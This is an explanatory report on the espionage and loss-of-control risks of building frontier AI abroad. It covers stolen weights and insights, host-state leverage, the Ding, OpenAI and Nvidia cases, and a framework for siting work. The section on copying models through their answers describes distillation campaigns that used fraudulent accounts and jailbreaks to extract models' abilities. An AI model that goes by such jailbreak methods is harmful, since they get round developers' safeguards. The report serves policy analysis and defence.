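# Building frontier AI abroad: espionage, loss of control and how to reduce the exposure

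## What building AI abroad means and what can be lost

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The few companies that build such models, most of them American or Chinese, now do part of the work abroad. Meta is planning a one-gigawatt data centre in Alberta, Canada, its largest outside the United States, according to *AI基建加速外迁* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The article also reports that Anthropic was considering at least 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in Australia, about as much as all the data centres then running there. Electricity shortages and local opposition in the United States drive much of this move abroad. Other firms go abroad for capital, customers or engineers.

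A developer's home state is the country where it has its headquarters, and a host state is another country where it has a site or office. Working in a host state exposes a developer to people, laws and money it would not face at home. How much could be taken from the developer, or brought under someone else's control, depends on which part of its work it does there.

### How a frontier model is made

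A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units joined by a very large number of connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and together the weights hold what the model has learned. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge from text, pictures and sound, and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Post-training refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and a great deal of human labour.

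Running a trained model is called inference. Most people use inference as customers, when they type a question and the model answers. Developers also run models for research. They test unfinished versions, have models write training data for other models, and give models problems in mathematics or programming and reward the attempts that succeed. This last method, reinforcement learning, is a form of training that consists largely of inference. A site that does "only inference" may therefore be helping to build the next frontier model.

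The final training run accounts for a small part of what developers spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about 23 and 12 per cent on final runs. Three companies are a small sample, but the pattern matters for security because a rival who learns which experiments worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost.

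Serving customers takes an amount of computing comparable to research and development. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development that year and $2.7 billion on inference, by Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

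All of this happens in data centres, which the industry measures by electrical power. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI converts that capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, so even in the United States another company usually runs the machines.

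Training can be done almost anywhere with enough power, while inference for customers works better close to the users, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Training abroad concentrates a great deal of value at one site. Serving customers abroad spreads copies of the weights across many sites, because each site needs its own copy to answer customers' questions.

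### What is worth taking

The weights are the finished product. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated that those of frontier models take up terabytes. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights, which its developer published as files totalling 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Nobody can memorise that much data or pass it on in conversation, but it fits on one portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in about three and a half hours.

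To use stolen weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network) and chips to run it on. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is much smaller and more people need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway. Running a stolen model is cheap. RAND estimated the cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for models of that time.

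Such a theft is permanent because no one can recover the copies once they are in circulation. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that make training cheaper or models better. They exist in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, describes some that run to tens of thousands of lines of code and others that take a few sentences to explain. An insight's value has little to do with its size. Experts consulted for the study thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

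Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately. A thief who steals an insight still has to train a model, but can use the insight to improve every model trained afterwards, given the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without these could still sell the insight to someone who has them. The theft of an insight cannot be undone, but the insight loses some of its value if others discover it independently, which may take weeks or years.

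Training data is also bulky, but it is usually less worth stealing. Much of it comes from the public internet or commercial suppliers, so a rival can collect or buy a good part of it legitimately. The exception is data that a developer makes for itself, such as human ratings of answers or worked solutions written by its own models. If someone copies this data, the developer can't undo the loss, just as it couldn't if someone copied the weights.

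A thief can copy the other assets but has to physically take chips, which leaves the owner without them. That makes the theft easier to notice and in principle reversible, by recovering the chips or buying new ones. Brookings notes that standalone processors such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. An owner can also lose the use of chips that stay in the building.

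### Five ways in which development becomes foreign

Two governments, sometimes three, can claim authority over the same data centre. A state has jurisdiction over its territory and over its nationals, including companies, wherever they operate. The country whose users have data at the site may also assert a claim. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 per cent of them, but 48 per cent by investment value. These figures are rough because over half of the projects had no identifiable operator, but they show that a data centre abroad can remain subject to the law of its operator's home state. Richardson and colleagues add that jurisdiction does not guarantee control, which depends on whether the government can enforce its claim and whether the company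 cooperates.

The table sets out who gains what kind of access by each route.

| Route | Physical access | Legal power | Financial hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site the developer runs abroad | Local staff and contractors; host state's police and inspectors | Host state, over the site and the people in it | Host state, through taxes, subsidies and power supply |
| Site a local partner runs | Partner's staff, every day | Host state, over the site and over the partner | Partner, as owner or landlord |
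| Research office abroad | Colleagues, visitors and cleaners; few chips to reach | Host state, over employees and premises | Usually little |
| Foreign shareholder | None by right | Shareholder, through votes, board seats and rights to information; its government, through the shareholder | Shareholder, above all when the developer needs more money |
| Foreign customers on the same chips | None; they come in over the network | Customer, under its contract; its government, through the customer | Customer, through the revenue it brings |

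A developer keeps the most control abroad when it runs its own site, because it picks the staff and holds the passwords. But the host state still controls the roads and power lines, and it may have legal powers to make the company disclose data or change how it operates. Brookings notes that even close allies do not always use such powers in line with American interests.

When a company builds with a local partner, the exposure depends largely on what the partner runs. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Microsoft operates its cloud software inside data centres that belong to G42, an AI company aligned with the Emirati government. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes the result as a Microsoft-run enclave in a G42 building. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company HUMAIN is expected to own and operate an entire set of computing sites built on Nvidia's chips. Both arrangements are called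 partnerships in press releases. The large campus planned near Abu Dhabi falls in between, because G42 owns the buildings and American firms expect to run the AI systems inside. The UAE is now splitting that campus into smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

A research office can seriously expose a developer even if it holds no equipment more valuable than laptops, because the staff know the developer's research insights. Google DeepMind, which is owned by an American company and has its headquarters in London, shows how large such a presence can become. People who work in the office are subject to the host state's law, and intelligence officers from that state or another can approach them socially.

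Foreign investors can buy a stake in a developer without hosting a site, and what they gain depends on the terms. Microsoft's $1.5 billion bought it a minority stake in G42 and a seat on the board, and a foreign fund could ask a frontier developer for the same. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion in November 2026, just as the company signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and energy companies (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If the funds invest, one state will be both a customer and a part-owner of OpenAI. Foreign investors can also own the data centres a developer uses. Australia's Macquarie and Singapore's state fund GIC will own new data centres in the United States that Anthropic rents (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*).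 This arrangement makes them Anthropic's landlords but gives them no vote in the company.

Foreign customers can rent time on the same chips remotely. The cloud operator's software keeps each tenant's work separate, and a hostile tenant would look for a flaw in that separation. It therefore matters who the tenants are, and G42 agreed to check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese entities. Microsoft has also considered what Chavez calls a vault within a vault, which would isolate the most advanced chips and the weights both physically and in software. Customers who only buy a model's answers can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on those answers. This requires no access to the weights.

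### Espionage and loss of control

Espionage is the secret taking of information. For example, a technician at a partner's site might copy a model's weights and hand them to an intelligence service. The service would then have the model too, but the developer could still train it, sell it or switch it off, and the developer's home state could still order it to do so.

Loss of control means that a host state, investor, partner or spy gains the power to stop, redirect, alter or freely copy the work, or that the home state can no longer inspect or halt it. (AI safety researchers use the same phrase for AI systems that escape human control, which is a separate subject.) Suppose that a host government, during a diplomatic quarrel, sends police to a data centre and locks out the developer's engineers. If the weights on the machines are encrypted and the keys are in another country, the developer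 has lost the site and its chips, but the government has learned nothing about the model.

There is no publicly known case of a host government seizing a frontier AI site, and the closest real cases match the risks only roughly. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recounts that OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and did not notify the authorities, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. The company kept control of its models, though by its own judgement the breach was not state espionage. The nearest case of loss without theft is from March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iran attacked from outside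 and never ran the sites, so this was a loss of use rather than a takeover.

If a developer has a large share of its computing in one country and cannot move it quickly, the host government can press for concessions because it is able to interfere, and may not need to seize anything. Brookings calls this structural leverage and expects it to be hard to unwind, given the cost of relocating. A large shareholder has similar leverage if the developer needs its money for the next funding round.

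Espionage and loss of control can also happen together. An intruder who can read the weights has committed espionage, and if they can also change the weights or the code that trains the next model, they have some control without the owner knowing. This is harder to discover than a seizure, which a developer notices within hours because its machines stop responding. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed inside critical American networks undetected for months or even years.

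## What foreign intelligence services have sought and taken so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign intelligence service has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The leaks RAND had counted by 2024 put weights into circulation, but no one has publicly tied them to a spy agency. The losses on record are documents about computing systems, recordings of meetings and a very large number of answers from models that paying customers could query. Most of the evidence comes from American prosecutors and agencies, and courts have tested little of it.

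### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The US Department of Justice sorted the material into seven categories of trade secrets. They covered the chips, network equipment and software that Google uses to join thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training and running large models, but Ding did not take a trained model.

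According to the indictment of March 2024, he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him escape detection. Tucker (2024) reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* that he was also secretly working with two companies in China while at Google. One of them was his own start-up. He pitched it to investors in Beijing in November 2023, at an event run by the investment firm MiraclePlus, according to The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial.

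Google's security staff noticed one later upload in early December 2023, and according to the indictment, Ding signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month, after downloading the stolen documents. Mugglehead's *Engineer charged with stealing Google's AI secrets for China, arrested in California* reports that Google learned only after he resigned that he had appeared in Beijing as chief executive of a company called Zhisuan. FBI agents searched his home in January 2024. The discovery came about nineteen months after the first upload.

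Prosecutors eventually charged Ding with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice pointed to his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

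In August, seven months after Ding was convicted of espionage, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would (The Standard, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stood, though Chhabria called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him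 (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The best-documented theft of AI secrets is therefore, in law, a private one, by a man who wanted to start a company. It is still bad news for defenders, because Google took a year and a half to discover a theft that the judge thought feeble, and did so after the thief had advertised himself in public. A professional spy would probably be harder to detect, since he would have little reason to pitch to investors.

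In a second, weaker case involving Google, the US Department of Justice has charged three Silicon Valley engineers over hundreds of files, some of them Google trade secrets, and alleges that sensitive data went to Iran. The engineers' employers were developing mobile processors, according to Iran International, so the case bears more on chip design than on frontier models.

### Copying models through their answers

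Distillation requires no insider, because any customer can ask a model questions and train another model on the answers. The developer sees the questions but may not know who is behind them.

Early in 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, Fox News reported. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could also reach. This helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot one account at a time. Google has described an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. In April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote to federal agencies that mostly China-based actors were using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get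 round a model's restrictions) to extract the abilities of US models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, AA26-251A, on distillation by companies based in China. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also described which models each company targeted and how it disguised its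 requests.

A billion tokens is about 750 million words. Developers pre-train large models on trillions of tokens, but a billion is plenty for post-training, where a smaller set of good answers can teach a model to reason or write code. The token count does not measure how much the six firms' models improved, and the firms may have done much of the work themselves.

It is also unclear how far the Chinese state is involved. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies wrote that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop reported that the agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy. The government could know about the campaigns and welcome them without having ordered them. On the published evidence, these are companies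 copying competitors' products. The location of the servers makes almost no difference to them, so a developer with every chip in Texas would face the same campaigns as one with half its chips in the Gulf.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a cybersecurity tool it offers only to a limited group, according to Security Management. Such access would let outsiders use the model, which is much less than having its weights.

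### Recordings at OpenAI and allegations at Nvidia

On 30 September 2026 security staff at OpenAI's San Francisco office found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. Company leaders used the room to meet government officials and discuss unpublished research, according to Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). Prosecutors say security cameras filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, entering the room without authorisation. Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* reports that on 5 October staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the office. The FBI arrested him four days later. He faces one charge of using or trying to use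 a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

Prosecutors also allege ties to the Saudi state. They say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They also say a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to fly out of the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers say he had booked one-way tickets for the family more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend his paternity leave at home.

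In November, Alfozan's defence told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). Magistrate Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

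But prosecutors also reported finding hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. Investigators date the installation behind the television to 28 September, so if both claims are right, most of those recordings must have come from another device. Prosecutors say he also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors may still show that he took valuable research, but so far they have not established whether he took it for anyone else.

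Nobody has established that anything was taken from Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier developers use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone whom investigators suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later, and said his return posed no risk to national security, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

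Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he apologised for falling short of the company's standards (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). China also denies the espionage allegation. Nvidia's board said early on that it had no reason to believe company secrets were compromised (William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, CSET, Georgetown University, 2026, *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction*). The company had announced an independent investigation, and lawmakers have signalled that theirs will continue.

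### What was taken, by whom and where

| Case | What was taken | By whom | Where | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Over 2,000 pages on Google's AI supercomputers | Employee with a start-up in China | Google's US network | Convicted of theft; espionage counts overturned; appeal pending |
| Engineers accused over Iran | Google files and other firms' chip secrets, allegedly | Three employees | Silicon Valley | Charged |
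| Distillation | Billions of tokens of model answers | Six Chinese companies, according to US agencies | Over the internet | Official accusation; China denied an earlier version |
| Mythos | Use of a restricted model, if the claims are right | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Anthropic announced an investigation in April |
| OpenAI recordings | Conversations, photographs and files, allegedly | Employee; no state role shown | San Francisco | Charged with interception |
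| Nvidia | Nothing established | Suspected Chinese operative | Not applicable | Disputed; investigations continue |

None of the six cases is known to have involved a frontier developer's site abroad, a foreign partner's data centre or a foreign shareholder in a developer. Three concern employees in California. In two cases, it was the employee who stood to receive foreign money. Ding sought Chinese investors for his start-up, and in the OpenAI case, Alfozan's alleged contact had a job for him in Saudi Arabia.

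The cases so far do not show that foreign sites are safe, because few frontier developers had large ones before 2026 and there was little abroad to steal from. The cases against employees also reached the courts because the FBI could make arrests in California. It has no such powers in Abu Dhabi, and a host government that had copied a model at a local site would be unlikely to prosecute anyone for it. The cases do show that developers who keep their work at home are still exposed to their own staff and customers. A foreign site adds to those risks, but the cases are not enough to measure by how much.

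### How much time a theft would save

Stolen weights can be valued by how long a government would otherwise have to wait to download an equally good model for free. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that wait at about three months as of 3 December 2026. He compared the benchmark scores of the best closed models on sale with those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights. The wait is longer in cybersecurity, which interests intelligence services most. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

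A thief who copies a model on the day it goes on sale and needs a month to get it running gains about two months of progress overall, and five or six in cybersecurity. Even this overstates the gain in ability, because the thief could have paid to use the same model, openly or through a proxy. Unlike paid access, having the weights lets the thief run the model without the developer watching, strip out its refusals and retrain it.

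These figures are rough, and the true gap may be wider, because open models can do better on benchmarks than in real work. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, is also one of the six firms in the September advisory. If distillation helped Kimi keep up, better defences against it would widen the gap and make stolen weights more valuable.

A model that the developer has not yet released is worth more, since the thief's lead starts earlier. The sum is simple:

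lead = months before release + gap to open models − months to get the copy running

If a thief copies a model four months before its release, the lead over anyone who relies on published weights is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months, or nine to ten months in cybersecurity. The four months are an assumption. Some models never go on general sale, and the lead then lasts until somebody else builds and publishes an equal model. Outsiders cannot rent or distil an unreleased model, so a government that wants one has to steal it or build its own. A government that had a strong hacking model before its opponents did could search their software for flaws that they did not yet have the tools to find.

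Algorithmic insights are harder to value, and could be worth more than any single model because they improve every later one. A method that halved the computing needed to train a model of a given quality would let a developer train as though it had twice as many chips, until its rivals found the same method. US export rules restrict Chinese developers' access to the best chips, and such a method would give them a way around the shortage.

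A rival that knows which experiments failed could also skip some of the work that takes up most of a developer's research computing. Ding's documents contained this kind of know-how, though a description of Google's own chips is of limited use to a company that cannot make or buy them.

### How far to trust the public record

Officials describe a larger threat than the court cases have shown. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In December, the NSA told Axios that foreign intelligence threats to AI labs "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA gave no examples, and it issued the statement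 partly to rebut reports that it was slowing AI development. Other evidence offers some support for the claim about people. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that applicants with false identities had targeted it, and that a Russian faces charges of stalking staff at the software company Palantir.

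In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the problem is that AI companies handle technology central to defence without the security and oversight that defence contractors have.

Hannas and Chang argue that an attempted intelligence operation is not, by itself, evidence that anyone stole technology or that export controls failed. Hannas co-edited a book on how China acquires foreign technology, so he is unlikely to make light of the problem. Espionage, smuggling, conflicts of interest and private misconduct can overlap, but each calls for different evidence and a different remedy. A government that confuses them may act against the wrong one and harm the talent and infrastructure that its policy was supposed to protect.

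Their other example is local opposition to data centres, one of the reasons for building abroad. In November 2026 American voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots, and some supporters of the centres blamed Chinese influence campaigns. CSET accepts that such campaigns took place but finds no proof that they changed how people voted. Many of the objections concerned electricity prices, water and noise, which exposing foreign propaganda would not resolve.

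Known cases, however, mostly involve spies who failed. If a service copies a model without being detected, no one is prosecuted, and a company that does find traces may keep quiet, as OpenAI did after its breach in 2023. The Ding case gives this argument some support. Google took nineteen months to catch a disorganised amateur, and did so only after he appeared in public, so a patient professional could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

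The small number of known cases doesn't show how many thefts have succeeded, because the known cases would look the same if none had. The distillation campaigns are weak indirect evidence against wholesale theft on behalf of the six companies involved, at least of the models they were querying. The companies would have had little reason to send millions of disguised queries to Claude and GPT if they already had the weights. The campaigns are much weaker evidence against theft by an intelligence service, which might keep a stolen model to itself and use it for hacking or analysis, where neither benchmark scores nor customer accounts would reveal it.

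## Deciding whether to build abroad, and in which country

A developer cannot judge from past cases how dangerous a site abroad would be, so it has to weigh the site's benefits against the harm the host state or its enemies could do. Americans have publicly debated this trade-off since May 2025, when President Trump toured the Gulf and announced agreements to build some of the world's largest AI data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

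### The case for building abroad

Supporters of the Gulf agreements include Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary; David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser; and the large American cloud companies. They argue that the Gulf has the electricity and money that American AI needs, that it is close to billions of potential users, and that if the United States does not sell to it, China will.

The argument about electricity is partly right. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that American construction was starting to stall because of energy shortages, permits and regulation. Brookings reports that connecting a large site to the American grid can take years in some regions, but that the United States is still among the fastest countries in the world at getting power to new sites. Developers there are also building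 private power plants beside their data centres faster than developers in most other large economies. A private plant avoids the queue for the grid, but it still needs gas turbines, which are scarce.

Local opposition may be the harder obstacle, because a company that generates its own power still needs permission to build. Brookings reported that by August 2026 bills to suspend new data centre construction were advancing in some states with support from both parties, and some counties had already suspended it. Some governors were turning to taxes on the energy that data centres use. In November, voters backed restrictions in nearly all the local ballots on data centres. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) reported that within days OpenAI promised to change how it builds, in what it called a community compact. The ballots covered only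 a few dozen places, though, and a developer that one county turns away can try another.

Spare power is limited in the Gulf too. At full capacity, the campus planned in Abu Dhabi could use up to a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). If the campus's 5 gigawatts is a quarter, the country now uses about 20, so the Emirates will probably have to build much of the supply for the campus. Their advantage is that the government can decide to build it without a county board's approval.

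Supporters also described the agreements as "a trillion‑dollar floodgate of capital", as quoted in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after they were announced. The biggest American companies can pay for a great deal themselves. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Developers such as OpenAI depend much more on outside investors. They can take Gulf money without building in the Gulf, because the UAE has also agreed to invest in data centres in the United States. However, the UAE offered the money in return for chips and may stop offering it if the chips stop coming.

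Being close to users is a good reason to serve customers from the Gulf, but not to train models there. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip over that distance would take about 32 milliseconds. A round trip between India and the eastern United States, which are roughly 12,000 kilometres apart, would take about 120 milliseconds. People notice the difference of about a tenth of a second in a spoken conversation, but not when a model works on a problem for ten minutes.

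The argument about China was weak in 2025, at least for projects of this size. Just Security cited projections that Huawei's manufacturer would make about 400,000 AI chips that year, probably fewer than China needed. The UAE alone was to be allowed 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, which are more advanced. The first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips. China's output may have grown since, and smaller deals could still draw countries towards Chinese technology. Egan has some sympathy with the argument, because countries rarely replace their computing infrastructure. But it supports selling chips and cloud services to the Gulf, which an American developer can do while still training its own best models at home.

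### The case against

The agreements have critics in both American parties. A group of Senate Democrats called them "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions", The Cipher Brief reported. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails". The administration officials most worried about China were also sceptical, according to Just Security, and Anthropic had called for keeping chips in democratic countries.

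Many of these critics feared that China would get the chips or the use of them. Supporters can fairly point to Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, who visited a data centre in the UAE and found its security robust in many ways. She said many of these sites bar Chinese nationals. Egan thought inspections could manage chip smuggling fairly well. She worried more about Chinese users renting the chips remotely through shell companies, and pointed out that even American law did not require cloud companies to check closely who their customers were.

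Guarding a building against Chinese visitors does not restrain the host government, which employs or licenses the guards. Adamson observed that allies may later become competitors, and that exported chips do not come back soon. According to Just Security, if the Gulf states decided that Washington had broken its side of the deal, or that AI had become too important to leave to foreigners, they could freeze their payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips.

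If training sites that take years to replace cluster in another country, the United States may become committed to defending it. Brookings compares this dependence, with some reservations, to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced semiconductors. Chavez adds that American companies might take positions on human rights or regulation that they would otherwise avoid, in order to keep their access to Gulf funds and customers. Just Security points out that companies that can build in the Gulf also have less reason to press for the permit and energy reforms that would let them build at home.

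The evidence for physical attack is stronger than the evidence for seizure or pressure by the host country. Iran has already bombed American data centres in the Gulf. No seizure is known to have happened, so the argument about seizure and pressure rests on what host countries could do and might one day want to do.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides specify whether they mean training models or serving them. Nearness to users and competition with China are reasons to serve finished models abroad, while the worst outcomes that critics describe concern the training of new ones. Brookings takes roughly this view, concluding that none of the risks necessarily rules out a foreign site and that governments should ask which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. In August 2026 it began a nine-month project to answer that question, with papers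 on the threats, how host countries' laws differ, and what governments and companies could do. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, helps fund the project, and Google has a stake in the answer. Developers are already signing contracts, so they need a rougher procedure in the meantime.

### Sorting the work

For each kind of work, a developer can start by asking what a thief would have after copying everything on the machines that run it, and what would stop if those machines became unavailable.

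Theft and shutdown would both do serious damage at a site used for frontier training. The machines hold an unreleased model and the code that trains it, so a thief would get both the most valuable weights and the methods used to produce them. If the site shuts down, the run stops, and few other sites may be large enough to continue it. The developer can at least choose the location based only on power and safety.

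Research inference may use an unreleased model, and the questions and results show what the developer is trying to improve, even though the work looks like serving customers from the outside. A stolen copy of the weights could be worth nearly as much as one stolen from the training site. An interruption does less harm, since a developer can usually split the work into batches and move them elsewhere.

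When a site only serves released models, anyone who steals the weights gets a model with a short and shrinking lead over free ones. The machines also process customers' questions, which may be sensitive. If the site fails, the developer can send the traffic to another region that has spare capacity, though answers will be slower.

These three categories are too coarse for some models. A released model with unusual hacking abilities may need the same protection as an unreleased one, and a developer may decide to serve only its smaller models in a country it trusts less. The developer would lose some sales, but a thief there could not take its best weights, because they would not be on the machines.

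### Judging the host

The host government's legal powers are the first thing to check, because a government that can order a company to hand over its data has no need to steal it. The developer's lawyers should find out who can issue such an order, whether it can cover encryption keys held in another country, whether the company may tell anyone about it and whether an independent court can overturn it. Brookings plans to compare national laws on these points but has not yet published the comparison.

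Legal protections are less reliable where the government can change the law at will. Egan said that the UAE and Saudi Arabia can override legislation overnight if their national interest requires it. In such a country, a statute that protects foreign companies offers little protection if government policy changes, so the developer has to rely on arrangements that work without the host's goodwill, such as keeping the encryption keys outside the host country.

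Allied democracies also insist on authority over American technology. Chavez points to France, where Microsoft takes part in a national cloud service called Bleu, and Germany, where T-Systems has a similar arrangement with Google Cloud. Both arrangements are meant to satisfy demands that American systems operate under local jurisdiction. A developer that builds in an allied country must still obey two governments, but it can usually go to court when their orders conflict.

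A developer should also consider whom the host's intelligence services work with. China is the largest trading partner of both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and Gulf oil sales to China supply much of the money that the two states have promised to invest in America. These trade ties do not show that Gulf services share intelligence with Beijing, and there is little public evidence either way. A developer will rarely get a reliable answer on its own and should ask its own government, which may know more than it can publish. It should also find out who backs its local partner, since a landlord close to the security services can give them access to the site more easily than an ordinary landlord could.

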